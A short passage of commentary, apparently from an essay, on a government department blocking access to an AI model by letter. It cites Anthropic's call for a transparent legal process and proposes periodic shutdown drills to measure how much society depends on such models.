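The episode is also better evidence of officials' power than of the public's. One department acted by letter, without publishing its evidence, and people in other countries lost access without having a say. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe AI, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could also require regular drills, in which a government switched off a widely used model for a day and recorded what stopped working. If the list grew longer each year, people would know they were losing the ability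 to do without such models.
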